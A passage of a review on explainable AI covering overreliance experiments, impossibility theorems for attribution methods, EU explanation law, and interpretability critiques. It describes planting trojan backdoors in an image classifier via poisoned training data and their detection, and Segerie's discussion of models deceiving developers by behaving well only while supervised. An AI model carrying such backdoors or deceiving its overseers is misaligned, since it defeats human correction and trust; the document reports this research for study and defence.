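In the first experiment, 340 people worked on mazes of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. As predicted, the highlighted path made no difference in small mazes, which people could solve at a glance, and reduced overreliance in the largest ones, where it also made people more accurate. The researchers had also expected an improvement in the medium mazes but did not find one.

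Other experiments, which brought the total to 731 participants, varied the effort of checking and the reward for being right:

- **Written directions.** Some people got the path as a list such as "left, left, up", which they had to trace through the maze themselves. They accepted as many wrong answers as people who had no explanation.
- **A warning colour.** In the largest mazes, some people saw the path turn blue after it crossed a wall. None of them accepted a wrong answer, but there were only 15 people in this group.
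- **Money.** People accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct one earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

The experiments show that explanations can reduce overreliance. They also suggest that paid volunteers with little at stake may make less effort than professionals. But a maze is an unusually favourable case, because anyone can see that a path through a wall is wrong. A loan officer who reads that low income took 20 points off an applicant's score has no such way to spot an error. If the explanation cites a missed payment, the officer can check that the payment was missed, but not whether the model gave it a sensible weight.

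*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023), by two members of Bansal's team, reaches a similar view. It argues that explanations improve decisions only as far as they let people verify the AI's recommendation, and that few explanations do.

### Explanations written by language models

Language models can now write a fluent explanation for almost any answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested some of these explanations on university students. The first task was to solve visual puzzles by working out the missing picture in a grid.

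In a study of 27 students, accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when they saw the AI's answer, and was 49% after they also saw an explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation.

A second study divided 100 students into five groups of 20, one of which worked without AI. Each student had ten hard puzzles, and the AI's answer was wrong on four of them. One group saw explanations written by the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the AI was wrong, these students rejected its answer and found the right one 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for the group that saw the probability the AI assigned to each possible answer.

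This evidence for showing confidence instead of explanations rests on small numbers. Each group had 20 students who each saw four wrong answers, so the percentages amount to 13 and 30 corrections out of 80. In the revised version of the paper, the differences across the four groups with AI help narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .055), and the groups' overall accuracy was similar. The two groups also had different AI systems. The probabilities came from DCNet, a network trained on these puzzles, and its wrong answers may have been easier to spot than Claude's.

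The third study gave the opposite result. Eighty students answered LSAT questions, with answers, explanations and probabilities from ChatGPT-5. The AI was again right on 60% of the questions.

| Help from the AI | AI mistakes corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 36.2% | 55.5% |
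| Answer and language model's explanation | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students with the language model's explanations were the only group to do better than the AI alone. The paper prints the same test statistic for both columns, so one may be a misprint, but the gap in accuracy is large. The expert explanations came from Bansal's experiment, which suggests that they failed in 2020 partly because of how they were written.

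Cohen and colleagues think written explanations suit the LSAT because the questions are also in words. A student can compare the explanation directly with the question, but has to translate a description of shapes in a grid back into pictures. This fits the theory that explanations help when they are easy to check. The probabilities were also less useful on the LSAT, because ChatGPT-5 often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer. The researchers can't separate these causes, since the tasks, AI systems and explanations changed together. Even with the best explanations, students failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

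Other experiments have had mixed results on whether explanations affect confidence. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes work by Steyvers and colleagues, involving 301 people, in which longer explanations made participants more confident in a language model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people were equally confident in their decisions whether they saw one of two kinds of explanation or none.

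Underreliance is sometimes the bigger problem. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports on teams of people who answered questions with AI help. The AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started with the right answer, but they missed 3.9% of the opportunities to take correct advice. Even an explanation that only made such cautious people agree with the AI more often might be an improvement.

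### What a perfectly rational user would gain

When an experiment finds no benefit from an explanation, either the explanation was bad or no explanation could have helped. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) uses decision theory to tell these cases apart.

A user has to choose an action a without knowing the true state of the world s, such as whether a patient has a disease. Each combination of action and state has a score u(a, s). A perfectly rational user who sees some information V works out the probability of each state and picks the action with the highest expected score. The average result is

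R(V) = E[ maxₐ E[ u(a, s) | V ] ]

and nobody with the same information can do better on average.

Suppose the user sees the model's input x and its output ŷ, and a program computes an explanation z from these two. Then

R(x, ŷ, z) = R(x, ŷ)

so the explanation adds nothing. A given x and ŷ always produce the same z, and seeing it therefore cannot change the probability of any state. By the same argument, a rational user who has x doesn't need ŷ either, because the model computed ŷ from x. AI predictions clearly do help real people, so the result is no reason to drop explanations. Both must help by making it easier for imperfect users to extract what is already in the input.

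The proof assumes that the user knows how inputs relate to outcomes, which no doctor or loan officer fully knows. It also assumes that the user can see all of the model's inputs. If the bank's model uses records that the loan officer cannot open, an explanation might reveal something new.

Guo and colleagues illustrate their method with a doctor who has to decide whether to do a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and doing no biopsy scores 0.5. It is therefore right to do one if the chance of disease is above 50%. Here is a small case with invented numbers. Of 100 patients,

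- 40 have a dark patch on the scan and no old scar, and 36 of them have the disease;
- 20 have a dark patch caused by an old scar, and 2 of them have the disease;
- 40 have no patch, and 4 of them have the disease.

The model flags all 60 patients with a patch. A busy doctor overlooks the scars and does a biopsy on each of them. The biopsies find 38 cases, and the other 40 patients score 0.5 each, so the average score is (38 + 20) / 100 = 0.58. A perfectly rational doctor notices every scar and does only 40 biopsies, which find 36 cases, for an average of (36 + 30) / 100 = 0.66. Now suppose a heat map outlining the scars makes the busy doctor notice half of them.

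| Who decides | Biopsies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who knows only that 42% of patients have the disease | 0 | 0.50 |
| The busy doctor, with the model's flags | 60 | 0.58 |
| The busy doctor, with flags and the heat map | 50 | 0.62 |
| A perfectly rational doctor, with or without the heat map | 40 | 0.66 |

The scan can add at most 0.16 (0.66 − 0.50) for someone who uses it perfectly. The busy doctor already gets half of that, so an explanation can add at most 0.08, and the heat map adds 0.04.

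If a trial had found that the doctor scored 0.58 both with and without the heat map, the problem would be the heat map, because a better explanation could have raised the score by up to 0.08. If the doctor had instead noticed every scar unaided, and so already scored the maximum of 0.66 without the heat map, the trial would again find no benefit, but no explanation could have provided one. The same would be true if the disease were equally common whatever the scan showed, because nobody could then score above 0.50.

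Other experiments fit this account. A patient person could work out the highlighted path from the maze and the proposed exit, and the number of bathrooms was already on the screen when a message drew attention to the unusual flats. In both cases people made better decisions because the researchers had made existing information easier to use. Guo and colleagues disagree with Fok and Weld's claim that an explanation must let people verify the answer. A sign that the model is unreliable, for instance, does not help people verify the answer in a particular case, but it could lead them to make better use of their own knowledge.

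Guo and colleagues also reanalysed two older experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Without explanations, their judgements captured only about a fifth of the useful information in the reviews, leaving plenty of room for improvement. LIME's highlighting raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting words at random raised it by 7, and the margins of error overlapped. Much of the benefit may therefore have had nothing to do with showing which words influenced the model. Perhaps any highlighting encouraged people to accept the advice of an AI that was better at the task than they were.

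The other was Bansal's experiment with beer and book reviews. Nearly all of the explanations added almost no useful information to what people's own decisions already reflected, so Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted the disappointing result. This is mainly a criticism of the explanations. It doesn't prove that the task was hopeless, since the reviews were unambiguous and people who saw the AI's confidence still misjudged about one beer review in nine.

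The method has practical limits. Every scan or review is different, so a program that treated each as unique could memorise the right answers and make the rational user look infallible. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar cases, but the estimate then depends on how they group them. Someone also has to choose the scores, such as the 0.5 for not doing a biopsy. The method measures an explanation's value only by how much it improves decisions, so it doesn't count the benefit of helping a refused applicant understand a decision that will not change.

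Within those limits, a bank could use it before paying for an explanation tool. The bank could ask loan officers to decide on old applications with the model's output but no explanations, then compare their decisions with what happened to the loans. If the officers had already used nearly all the relevant information in the files, the bank would have little reason to buy the tool.

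## From 2022: proofs that explanations of complex models can carry no information

An explanation that doesn't improve a loan officer's decisions might still help people learn how the bank's model behaves. For instance, a refused applicant who sees that income scored minus 20 will probably conclude that earning more would help. Theorists have proved that when the model is complex, such a conclusion may be no better than a guess. Their proofs also matter for the law, because companies in the European Union must now explain certain automated decisions to the people affected.

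### One score, two opposite models

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies attribution methods that are both complete and linear. It appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024.

A method is complete if its scores add up to the gap between the model's output for the input x and its average output over a baseline:

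φ₁ + … + φₚ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

Here X is a random input from the baseline. For SHAP the baseline is usually the training data, and for integrated gradients it is usually a single input, such as a black image. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of single-feature functions f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ), the method gives feature j the same score it would get if fⱼ were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

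Completeness causes the trouble. If a model uses only income, the two properties together give every other feature a score of zero, so income gets the whole gap. If the model gives an applicant on £30,000 a 40% chance of repaying and the average applicant 70%, income scores minus 30.

Two such models could both give a 40% chance of repaying at an income of £30,000, while around that income the chance goes up with income in the rising model and down in the falling model. The average depends mainly on applicants with quite different incomes, so a designer can adjust each model far from £30,000 until its average is 70%. Income then scores minus 30 in both, and the applicant can't tell from the score whether a pay rise would help or hurt. The designer could also leave the rising model unchanged near £30,000 and lower its average to 20%, which would change the score to plus 20.

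Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this works for any feature, any score and any two ways the model might behave near the applicant. Some of the baseline has to lie away from the applicant, and the class of possible models has to include functions made of a few straight pieces, which neural networks of reasonable size can reproduce. Suppose a user has some rule for deciding from the scores whether the output rises or falls with income. Let r be the rule's lowest chance of being right about any rising model, and s its lowest chance of being right about any falling model. Then

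r + s ≤ 1

Tossing a coin already achieves ½ + ½ = 1, so no rule can guarantee a better result than guessing.

Bilodeau and colleagues cite an example of such a conclusion from a 2021 study of cancer trials, in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an entry requirement had no effect on the trial's survival result. A value of zero could not establish that, though the theorem doesn't show that Liu and colleagues were wrong about any requirement.

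A guarantee has to hold in the worst case, and the methods might do better on the models people actually train. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded whether raising or lowering it gave the higher output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing on both questions in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but no better than guessing on images.

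The theorem does not apply to linear models, because someone who knows the baseline can work out a linear model's weights from its scores. For a complex model, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model's behavior directly. For example, a bank that wants to know whether more income would help an applicant can run the model with higher incomes.

That is easy for one feature, but the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. In their example, an analyst wants to know whether ten pixels of a watermark affect a network's output. The analyst would need about 20,000 runs to have a 90% chance of detecting a 1% change in the output when the pixels change by 5%. Even this estimate assumes a known limit on how fast the output can change.

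### What an explanation rules out

In 2023, Ulrike von Luxburg's gut feeling was that nobody would be able to guarantee explainability, and she is one of the researchers who have since looked for a proof. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) starts from the conjecture that a model can have useful explanations for all its outputs only if it is already simple. Its framework covers more methods than the earlier theorem and doesn't require specifying in advance what the user wants to find out.

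Let F be the set of all functions that the model could be, as far as the user knows. If the user knows only that the model is a decision tree, F contains every decision tree. The user then sees the output f(x₀) for an input x₀, which rules out every function with a different output there. The remaining set is

F_predict = { g in F : g(x₀) = f(x₀) }

An explanation cuts this down further, to

F_explain = { g in F_predict : the explanation also fits g at x₀ }

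Nearly every explanation rules out something, but what it rules out may be trivial. A decision tree's output changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. A user who learns that the gradient at x₀ is zero can rule out only the trees with a step exactly at x₀.

Günther and colleagues therefore use a stricter definition. Suppose the user picks some other inputs at random, for which the functions in F_predict can give various combinations of outputs. The explanation is informative if there is a non-zero chance of picking inputs for which the functions in F_explain can't produce all those combinations. It is uninformative if every combination remains possible however many inputs the user picks. In that case, the user knows no more about how the model treats those inputs than before seeing the explanation.

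An explanation can be perfectly faithful and still fail this test. For example, one that only repeats the model's output is always true but adds no information.

### A gradient of 2

Suppose a bank's model takes one input, an applicant's income in some convenient unit, and approves anyone with a positive score. An approved applicant has income x₀ and a score of 0.3, and the bank reports that the score's gradient at x₀ is 2. The applicant's income is about to fall by 0.2, and they want to know whether the bank would still approve them.

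If the score follows a straight line, it will be 0.3 − 2 × 0.2 = −0.1, and the bank will refuse. But the function

f(x) = 0.3 + 2(x − x₀) · exp(−((x − x₀)/0.02)²)

also has a score of 0.3 and a gradient of 2 at x₀. It bends back almost at once, and at x₀ − 0.2 its score is 0.3 again, so the bank will approve. The gradient is correct for both functions and doesn't settle the question.

Suppose the bank also guarantees that the second derivative, which measures how fast the gradient changes, is never larger than 1 in size. By Taylor's theorem, the true score at x₀ − 0.2 then differs from the straight line by at most ½ × 1 × 0.2² = 0.02. It is therefore between −0.12 and −0.08, so the applicant knows that the bank would refuse. They can also work out that approval turns into refusal when income has fallen by between 0.145 and 0.156. The guarantee rules out the curve that bends back, because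 its second derivative reaches almost 200.

With a limit of 100 instead of 1, the score at x₀ − 0.2 could be anything from −2.1 to 1.9. The gradient would still be informative by the formal definition, because it would restrict the scores very close to x₀, but it wouldn't help the applicant. Günther and colleagues accept that their definition doesn't measure how much information an explanation carries, and that being informative is necessary but not sufficient for an explanation to be useful.

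Bilodeau and colleagues had found gradients reliable for small enough changes. As the example shows, this is little help to the applicant, who can't tell which changes are small enough without a limit on how fast the gradient changes.

### The results for each method

Günther and colleagues prove similar results for SHAP, counterfactuals and anchors. The inventors of LIME introduced anchors in 2018. An anchor is a rule that the input satisfies, and other inputs that satisfy it usually get the same decision. For example, a bank might report that it refuses 95% of applicants who earn less than £35,000 and have missed a payment.

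| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be any of these | Informative for these |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiable functions, even with a limit on the gradient's size | Functions with limits on both the gradient and how fast it changes |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Decision trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | Decision trees of any depth | Decision trees of limited depth |
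| Anchor with no exceptions | – | Decision trees of any depth |
| Counterfactual, not necessarily the nearest | Deep trees, continuous functions and differentiable functions | Decision trees of limited depth |
| Counterfactual, certain to be the nearest | – | Deep trees, continuous functions and differentiable functions |

The proofs for the uninformative cases use the same idea as the bent curve above. A sufficiently flexible function can match the explanation by changing in a tiny region, and take any values elsewhere. SHAP scores depend on more of the model than a gradient does, but only on its average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with x₀. If every feature is continuous, random applicants almost never share an exact value with x₀, so a deep tree can treat them in any way and keep the same scores.

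SHAP fails even for additive models, where its scores are exactly right. Each score equals the height of that feature's curve at the applicant's value, minus the curve's average. But if the curve can jump, a user can't infer its height at £31,000 from its height at £30,000. A user who can see the whole curve, as in Caruana's pneumonia model, can read both heights from it and doesn't need SHAP.

The nearest counterfactual is informative because any smaller change would leave the decision unchanged. If £45,000 is the nearest point at which the bank would approve an applicant, it would refuse the same applicant at £40,000. But most software searches for a close counterfactual without guaranteeing that it is the closest. Even that guarantee would cover only smaller changes, so the applicant still wouldn't know whether £46,000 is safe, because a complicated model could approve at £45,000 and refuse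 at £46,000.

Günther and colleagues prove that any finite number of explanations is still uninformative for the flexible classes in the table, provided that any anchors among them don't overlap. The proof concerns what a user can conclude with certainty. The researchers leave open whether many explanations could support probable conclusions.

### Trained models and the worst case

All these theorems depend on which functions the model might be. Real networks may be much smoother than the functions in the proofs, and the success of gradients on some of Bilodeau's tables suggests that some are. But users would need to know that their own model is one of the smooth ones, and Bilodeau and colleagues saw no way, without strong additional knowledge, to tell in advance which method would work. Günther and colleagues illustrate the risk with a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees)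 whose decision changes back when the input moves a tiny distance from the counterfactual.

The results of Günther and colleagues also cover only tables, not text or images, and most assume continuous features. The proof for SHAP doesn't apply directly to columns such as the number of missed payments in credit records, where many applicants share the same value. Günther and colleagues found SHAP informative for functions that are constant within each cell of a fixed grid, which is closer to that situation.

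They still accept explanations as a rough guide for exploring data or debugging code, where an occasional false lead may not matter much. A developer can check a suspicious attribution by running the model on altered inputs, but a refused applicant usually can't.

Their remedy is to publish a guarantee about the model together with the explanation. Suppose the bank's software finds that the applicant would be approved at £45,000, with a score of 0.1. If the bank also guarantees that the score never changes by more than 0.02 for each £1,000 of income, then any income between £40,000 and £50,000 would be enough, as long as nothing else changed. But someone has to establish that guarantee for the real model, and a very loose one would be as little use as the limit of 100 on the second derivative. Von Luxburg is due to give a talk on the subject in December 2026. In her abstract for NeurIPS (2026),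 she proposes adding "concrete, valid interpretations" to explanations, and she questions the legal use of post-hoc explanations for complex models.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people subject to fully automated decisions with serious effects have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and, in many such cases, a right to contest the decision. The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions based on certain high-risk systems. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

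The leading case on the GDPR right began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract that would have cost €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, yet *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that the customer's credit score was good. Dun & Bradstreet told the customer little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough, but the authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that Dun & Bradstreet had already met its obligations.

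The customer challenged that decision in a Vienna court, which appointed an expert. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the expert thought the company should disclose, among other things, the customer's data, the mathematical formula, the value the customer received for each factor and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the same method had produced in the six months before and after, so that the customer could check the answer.

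The Court of Justice of the European Union gave its ruling on 27 February 2025. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that a company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied", so that people can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation, but it may be appropriate to say how far different data would have changed the result.

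That suggestion closely resembles a counterfactual explanation, which can be true without showing how a complex model uses income in general. The court mainly requires a description of the procedure and principles, which is closer to such a general account, but SHAP scores don't reliably provide that either.

The theorems may not have mattered in the Austrian case. The expert's list of factors, values and ranges suggests that the company used a points table, which it could explain by showing the customer the relevant rows. A lender that uses a large neural network has no such table, so Rudin's advice to use simple models would also make it easier to comply with the law.

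### When the explainer is the opponent

Even where an explanation is informative, the company that provides it may not want to help the person who receives it. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative settings, such as debugging, from adversarial ones, such as a dispute over a refused loan. A bank that expects a challenge has an interest in explanations that nobody can use against it, and it can choose them from many defensible explanations without lying.

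One choice is the group SHAP compares the applicant with. Suppose a score adds two points for each £1,000 of income and subtracts 20 for a missed payment. An applicant who earns £30,000 and has missed a payment scores 60 − 20 = 40. If the comparison group also earns £30,000 on average but has never missed a payment, SHAP attributes 0 to income and −20 to the missed payment. If everyone in the group has missed a payment and they earn £45,000 on average, it attributes −30 to income and 0 to the missed payment. Both answers follow from the formula, and the bank can report whichever is harder to dispute.

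The bank can also choose the method, its settings and the model. On a standard German credit dataset, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for boosted trees also worked for logistic regression. On a diabetes dataset, a linear model and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but SHAP could explain the same prediction quite differently for each model.

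To check the company's explanations, an examiner appointed by a court or regulator would have to run the model on inputs of their own choice. An examiner who can do this can also test the model for discrimination directly, so Bordt and colleagues advise examiners to ignore the explanations.

A regulator could prescribe one method, with fixed settings and a fixed comparison group. That would remove some of the bank's freedom, but the bank would still choose the model, and two equally accurate models can have different explanations. Bordt and colleagues conclude that a society unwilling to allow companies this discretion should forbid black boxes in such decisions and require interpretable or otherwise constrained models. They expect explanations of interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research that had tested this in a dispute.

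### Evidence that could overturn a decision

An honest explanation may still be poor evidence that a decision was wrong. In an example from *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026), asking for a larger loan would, according to LIME, have improved an applicant's chances. The applicant might cite this seemingly absurd result as proof that the model is faulty, but the model could be wrong about larger loans and still right about the one requested. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that when LIME, counterfactuals or anchors conflict with common sense, the conflict shows at most that the model makes an error somewhere near the applicant's case. Most models make errors somewhere, so this is weak grounds for reversing a particular decision.

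They recommend other kinds of evidence, the most straightforward being a mistake in the data. If the bank has recorded a missed payment that never happened, the applicant can prove the mistake and ask what the decision would be without it. Freiesleben and colleagues want applicants to have limited access to the model for such questions. A counterfactual explanation could give the same answer if it happened to concern the missed payment, but access lets the applicant choose the question.

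An applicant could also point to other models that the bank might just as well have used. Suppose the bank's training process could equally have produced any of 100 models, of which 70 would refuse the applicant and 30 would approve. At least 30 of the models must then be wrong about this applicant, whichever decision is right. This shows that the refusal is uncertain, but not that it is wrong, since the 70 models may be right. The applicant's argument would be much stronger if most of the models would approve the application.

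Finally, the applicant could offer relevant facts that were missing from the model's input. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a student who answers an accusation of cheating with early drafts and handwritten notes. No explanation of the model could reveal this kind of error, because the model may have correctly processed the data it had. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) also argues that the source of an error sometimes lies outside the model's internal logic.

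Freiesleben and colleagues say that the GDPR arguably already gives people rights to all this evidence, and that a company which provides only standard explanations does not do enough to comply. Their interpretation is not settled law. They acknowledge that training many models and answering every applicant would be a burden, and that access to a model may expose trade secrets.

Their proposal works best when the bank wants to correct its mistakes, and they don't say who should provide the evidence when it doesn't. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling partly answers this question by requiring a company that claims trade secrecy to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. If that authority could also run the model, it could test it directly, as Bordt and colleagues recommend, without publishing the company's secrets.

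## From 2023: the complaint that the tools do no useful engineering

If explanation tools help anyone, they should help engineers find and fix faults, because engineers can run a model on any input and change its weights. In 2022 and 2023, AI safety researchers, who work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, argued that the tools rarely did this.

In *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), Räuker, Ho and colleagues surveyed more than 300 works on the inner workings of neural networks and judged the state of research "largely unproductive". They found that researchers often treated a plausible explanation of a network as an established fact. Many papers showed only their best examples, often from small networks doing simple tasks, and some explanations took experts many hours to produce. Methods developed this way may work only on the simplest things a network does, because those make the best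 examples. They recommended testing methods on parts of a network picked at random or by someone who wants the method to fail.

Räuker and colleagues sorted the works by the part of the network they explain but did not score them for usefulness, so "largely unproductive" is the informed opinion of four researchers. They complained that few methods could compete with other tools in real applications. They also wrote that a number of techniques had proved useful for debugging, and that exploratory work should continue.

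### The dog neuron

In 2023 Stephen Casper, one of the four, extended the argument to the rest of the field in his 12-post *Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*. It distinguishes three grades of evidence. Suppose a researcher generates an image that strongly activates one neuron in an image classifier, and the image looks like a dog.

1. **Intuition.** The researcher announces that the neuron detects dogs. This is only a hypothesis.
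2. **An ad hoc measure.** The researcher runs some photographs through the network and finds that the neuron responds more to dogs than to other things. This is better, since the result could have gone the other way. But the neuron may be doing something more complicated, and researchers who invent their own tests can choose ones that flatter their methods. Casper admits to having published work of this grade.
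3. **A useful task.** The researcher removes the neuron. The network can no longer recognise dogs, even in unfamiliar kinds of picture, but does everything else as well as before.

The third result is stronger evidence because it shows that the researcher understands the neuron well enough to control what the network does, although a classifier that can't recognise dogs is not useful in itself. A neuron that detects dogs could still fail this test if other neurons also detected them. Räuker and colleagues note that the effect of disturbing one neuron can depend on which others a researcher disturbs at the same time.

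Casper accepts three kinds of test. For the language model that responded to the names of certain universities, an engineer could predict how it will behave on new inputs, such as which unusual loan applications it will mishandle, and then run those inputs to check. The engineer could also control the model by editing it, perhaps switching off the neurons that respond to university names and checking that only the unwanted behaviour disappears. Or the engineer could replace the model with something simpler that makes the same decisions, such as a list of rules.

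Casper also sees no important difference between interpretability tools and other techniques for evaluating or debugging models, and concludes that researchers should judge them all by the same standard. On this view, a study of a network's neurons should not be rated above a simple test just because it is harder to do.

### Four papers from one conference

To get an unbiased sample, Casper searched the papers accepted at NeurIPS 2021 for titles containing "interpretability". There were four, and in Casper's view none tested its method on anything of practical value:

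- One traced the outputs of an image model back to its training examples, but tested this only on two collections of small images and with no rival method.
- One proposed a logical language for describing models. Its only experiments measured how quickly a program could check statements about decision trees.
- One made an image model faster and called its heat maps obviously better than those of other methods.
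- One trained networks to have cleaner saliency maps, but compared the results only with a random baseline.

Casper avoided picking easy targets, and the four papers make the standard clear, but they are too few to show how many interpretability papers fail it. Even if half of all such papers met the standard, a random four would all fail it one time in sixteen. The search also missed titles with "interpretable" or "explainable", and Casper alone judged the papers. The paper on logic failed the standard, but it was never meant to offer a practical tool.

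The "growing consensus" that Casper reported also had a narrow base. His reading list of critical works had seven entries, two of which he had co-written. Some of the other critics on the list disagreed with each other. Rudin hoped to replace black boxes, while Krishnan doubted that they were a problem in their own right.

### Faults planted on purpose

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, built a benchmark that met Casper's standard more closely. They planted 12 trojans in an image classifier with 1,000 categories. A trojan is a hidden fault that makes a network give a particular wrong answer when a certain trigger appears. They planted the trojans by training the network a little further on data in which a small share of the images contained a trigger and had the wrong label.

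| Kind of trojan (four of each) | Example of a trigger | Wrong answer | How often the triggers worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A smiley emoji pasted into the picture | Bullfrog | 92–98% |
| Style | The whole picture redrawn to look like elephant skin | Ice cream | 82–100% |
| Natural object | A fork in the photograph | Cicada | 31–43% |

An ordinary accuracy test can miss such faults because the test images may not contain the trigger, and it can miss real faults for the same reason. But here the researchers knew the triggers, so they had the list of correct explanations that Freiesleben and König said benchmarks lacked.

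Most explanation tools were unsuitable for the task. LIME, SHAP and saliency maps explain a network's output for an existing input, but an engineer who has a picture of a smiley that the network labels "bullfrog" has already found the fault. The task needed feature synthesis, which creates inputs from scratch. A program might start with a random patch and keep adjusting it to raise the network's score for "cicada", ideally producing something like a fork. The team tested seven existing feature synthesis methods and two new ones of its own. Casper knew of no others that suited the task.

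The researchers gave 16 attribution tools an easier test, supplying images that already contained a patch trigger and measuring how well each tool's map matched the patch's location. Most of the tools struggled to do better than an edge detector, the simple program whose output had closely resembled saliency maps in 2018.

In the main test, 1,000 people looked at images from the synthesis methods and chose each trigger from eight options. Each of the nine methods had its own group of 100 people, and a tenth group saw the images from all nine. With the best method, people were right 49% of the time, compared with the 12.5% expected from guessing.

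If everyone who did not recognise a trigger guessed at random, that score means about 42% of answers came from real recognition. No method helped much with the four style trojans. If people only guessed on those, they must have been right about two-thirds of the time on the other eight. The images clearly contained information about the faults, even though the programs that produced the images had not been told what to look for.

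In other ways the test was too easy. A real engineer has no list of eight options to choose from, and networks tend to learn trojans more strongly than ordinary faults. The triggers were also things people can recognise. On AXRP, Casper described an experiment in which researchers added barely noticeable patterns to images and labelled the images to match the patterns. Most of the labels looked wrong to people, but a network trained on these images could classify ordinary pictures. Some real faults may depend on patterns like these, which no picture would make obvious. Casper and colleagues themselves doubted that failing the benchmark was strong evidence against a tool.

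The best of the seven existing methods came from an earlier paper by Casper, and the team's two new methods were also among the top performers. Freiesleben and König had complained about researchers winning on benchmarks they had designed, as happened here. The known answers and outside participants make this result more credible than most such results, but the choice of task may still have favoured the team's methods.

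A competition the following year let other researchers try. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that one team beat the 49% record with a modified version of one of the benchmark's own methods. Entrants could also try to identify four secret triggers using any method: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Five entries got 15 of their 20 combined guesses right, and two of them identified all four triggers.

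Both entries compared the faulty network with a normal one. This helps a great deal because anything that affects only the faulty network is suspicious, but an engineer whose model has gone wrong on its own may have no normal copy to compare it with. Over the two years, researchers found methods that could reveal every patch and object trojan, but the style trojans remained too hard to reveal.

The results still fall short of Casper's own standard in one respect. People's answers were compared only with guessing, so nobody knows whether an engineer could have found the fork sooner by showing the network photographs of common objects.

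### Segerie's case against the safety hopes

Segerie (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, was more concerned with what safety researchers hoped to achieve. Neel Nanda had listed 20 ways interpretability might reduce the risks from AI, and Segerie rejected most of them. His main argument was that other methods can probably achieve any goal people have for interpretability more easily.

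One hope was that understanding today's models would help predict the abilities of future ones. Segerie replied that researchers usually discover an ability first and explain it later. For instance, they could see from ordinary tests that language models suddenly get better at copying sequences during training. Studying the network's internals only showed which parts were responsible.

Another hope was that interpretability would catch a model that deceives its developers. In 2023, Segerie thought this was far out of reach. Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, had described eight levels of interpretability, of which only the top two would help against deception. Segerie put the field at level two. There might also be nothing to find, because a model could behave well under supervision without any plan for what to do once supervision stopped. Segerie expected developers to discover deception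 by prompting the model instead.

Some researchers hoped to list every feature in a model and check the list for dangerous ones. Segerie objected that a feature that responds to guns may only enable the model to recognise guns. The danger depends on how features work together, much as a chemical's danger depends on more than which atoms it contains. This is a good argument against using such a list to certify a model as safe, but a weaker one against using it to decide what to test next.

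Segerie also worried that interpretability might do harm by giving people a false sense of understanding, helping companies build more powerful models, and attracting too many young researchers. At one training course in June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects were about interpretability. One of the course's organizers replied that the projects were meant to teach engineering skills, not to set research priorities.

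Segerie opened the post by warning that he had deliberately made his claims too strong. In a later review, he withdrew some of them. He thought he had probably been wrong about the harm, and that "out of reach" was a little too strong for detecting deception, though other methods were still much simpler. Sparse autoencoders had worked better than he expected, and he praised a study in which expert chess players learned new ideas from the program AlphaZero. He also regretted dismissing the value of scientific understanding. But he still couldn't name a mechanistic technique that beat ordinary methods at a practical task on a realistic model.

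His claims about what the tools could do at the time held up best. The claims he softened were mostly predictions, which suggests that critics should be more careful when they say what the field will never achieve.

### Uses that nobody can foresee

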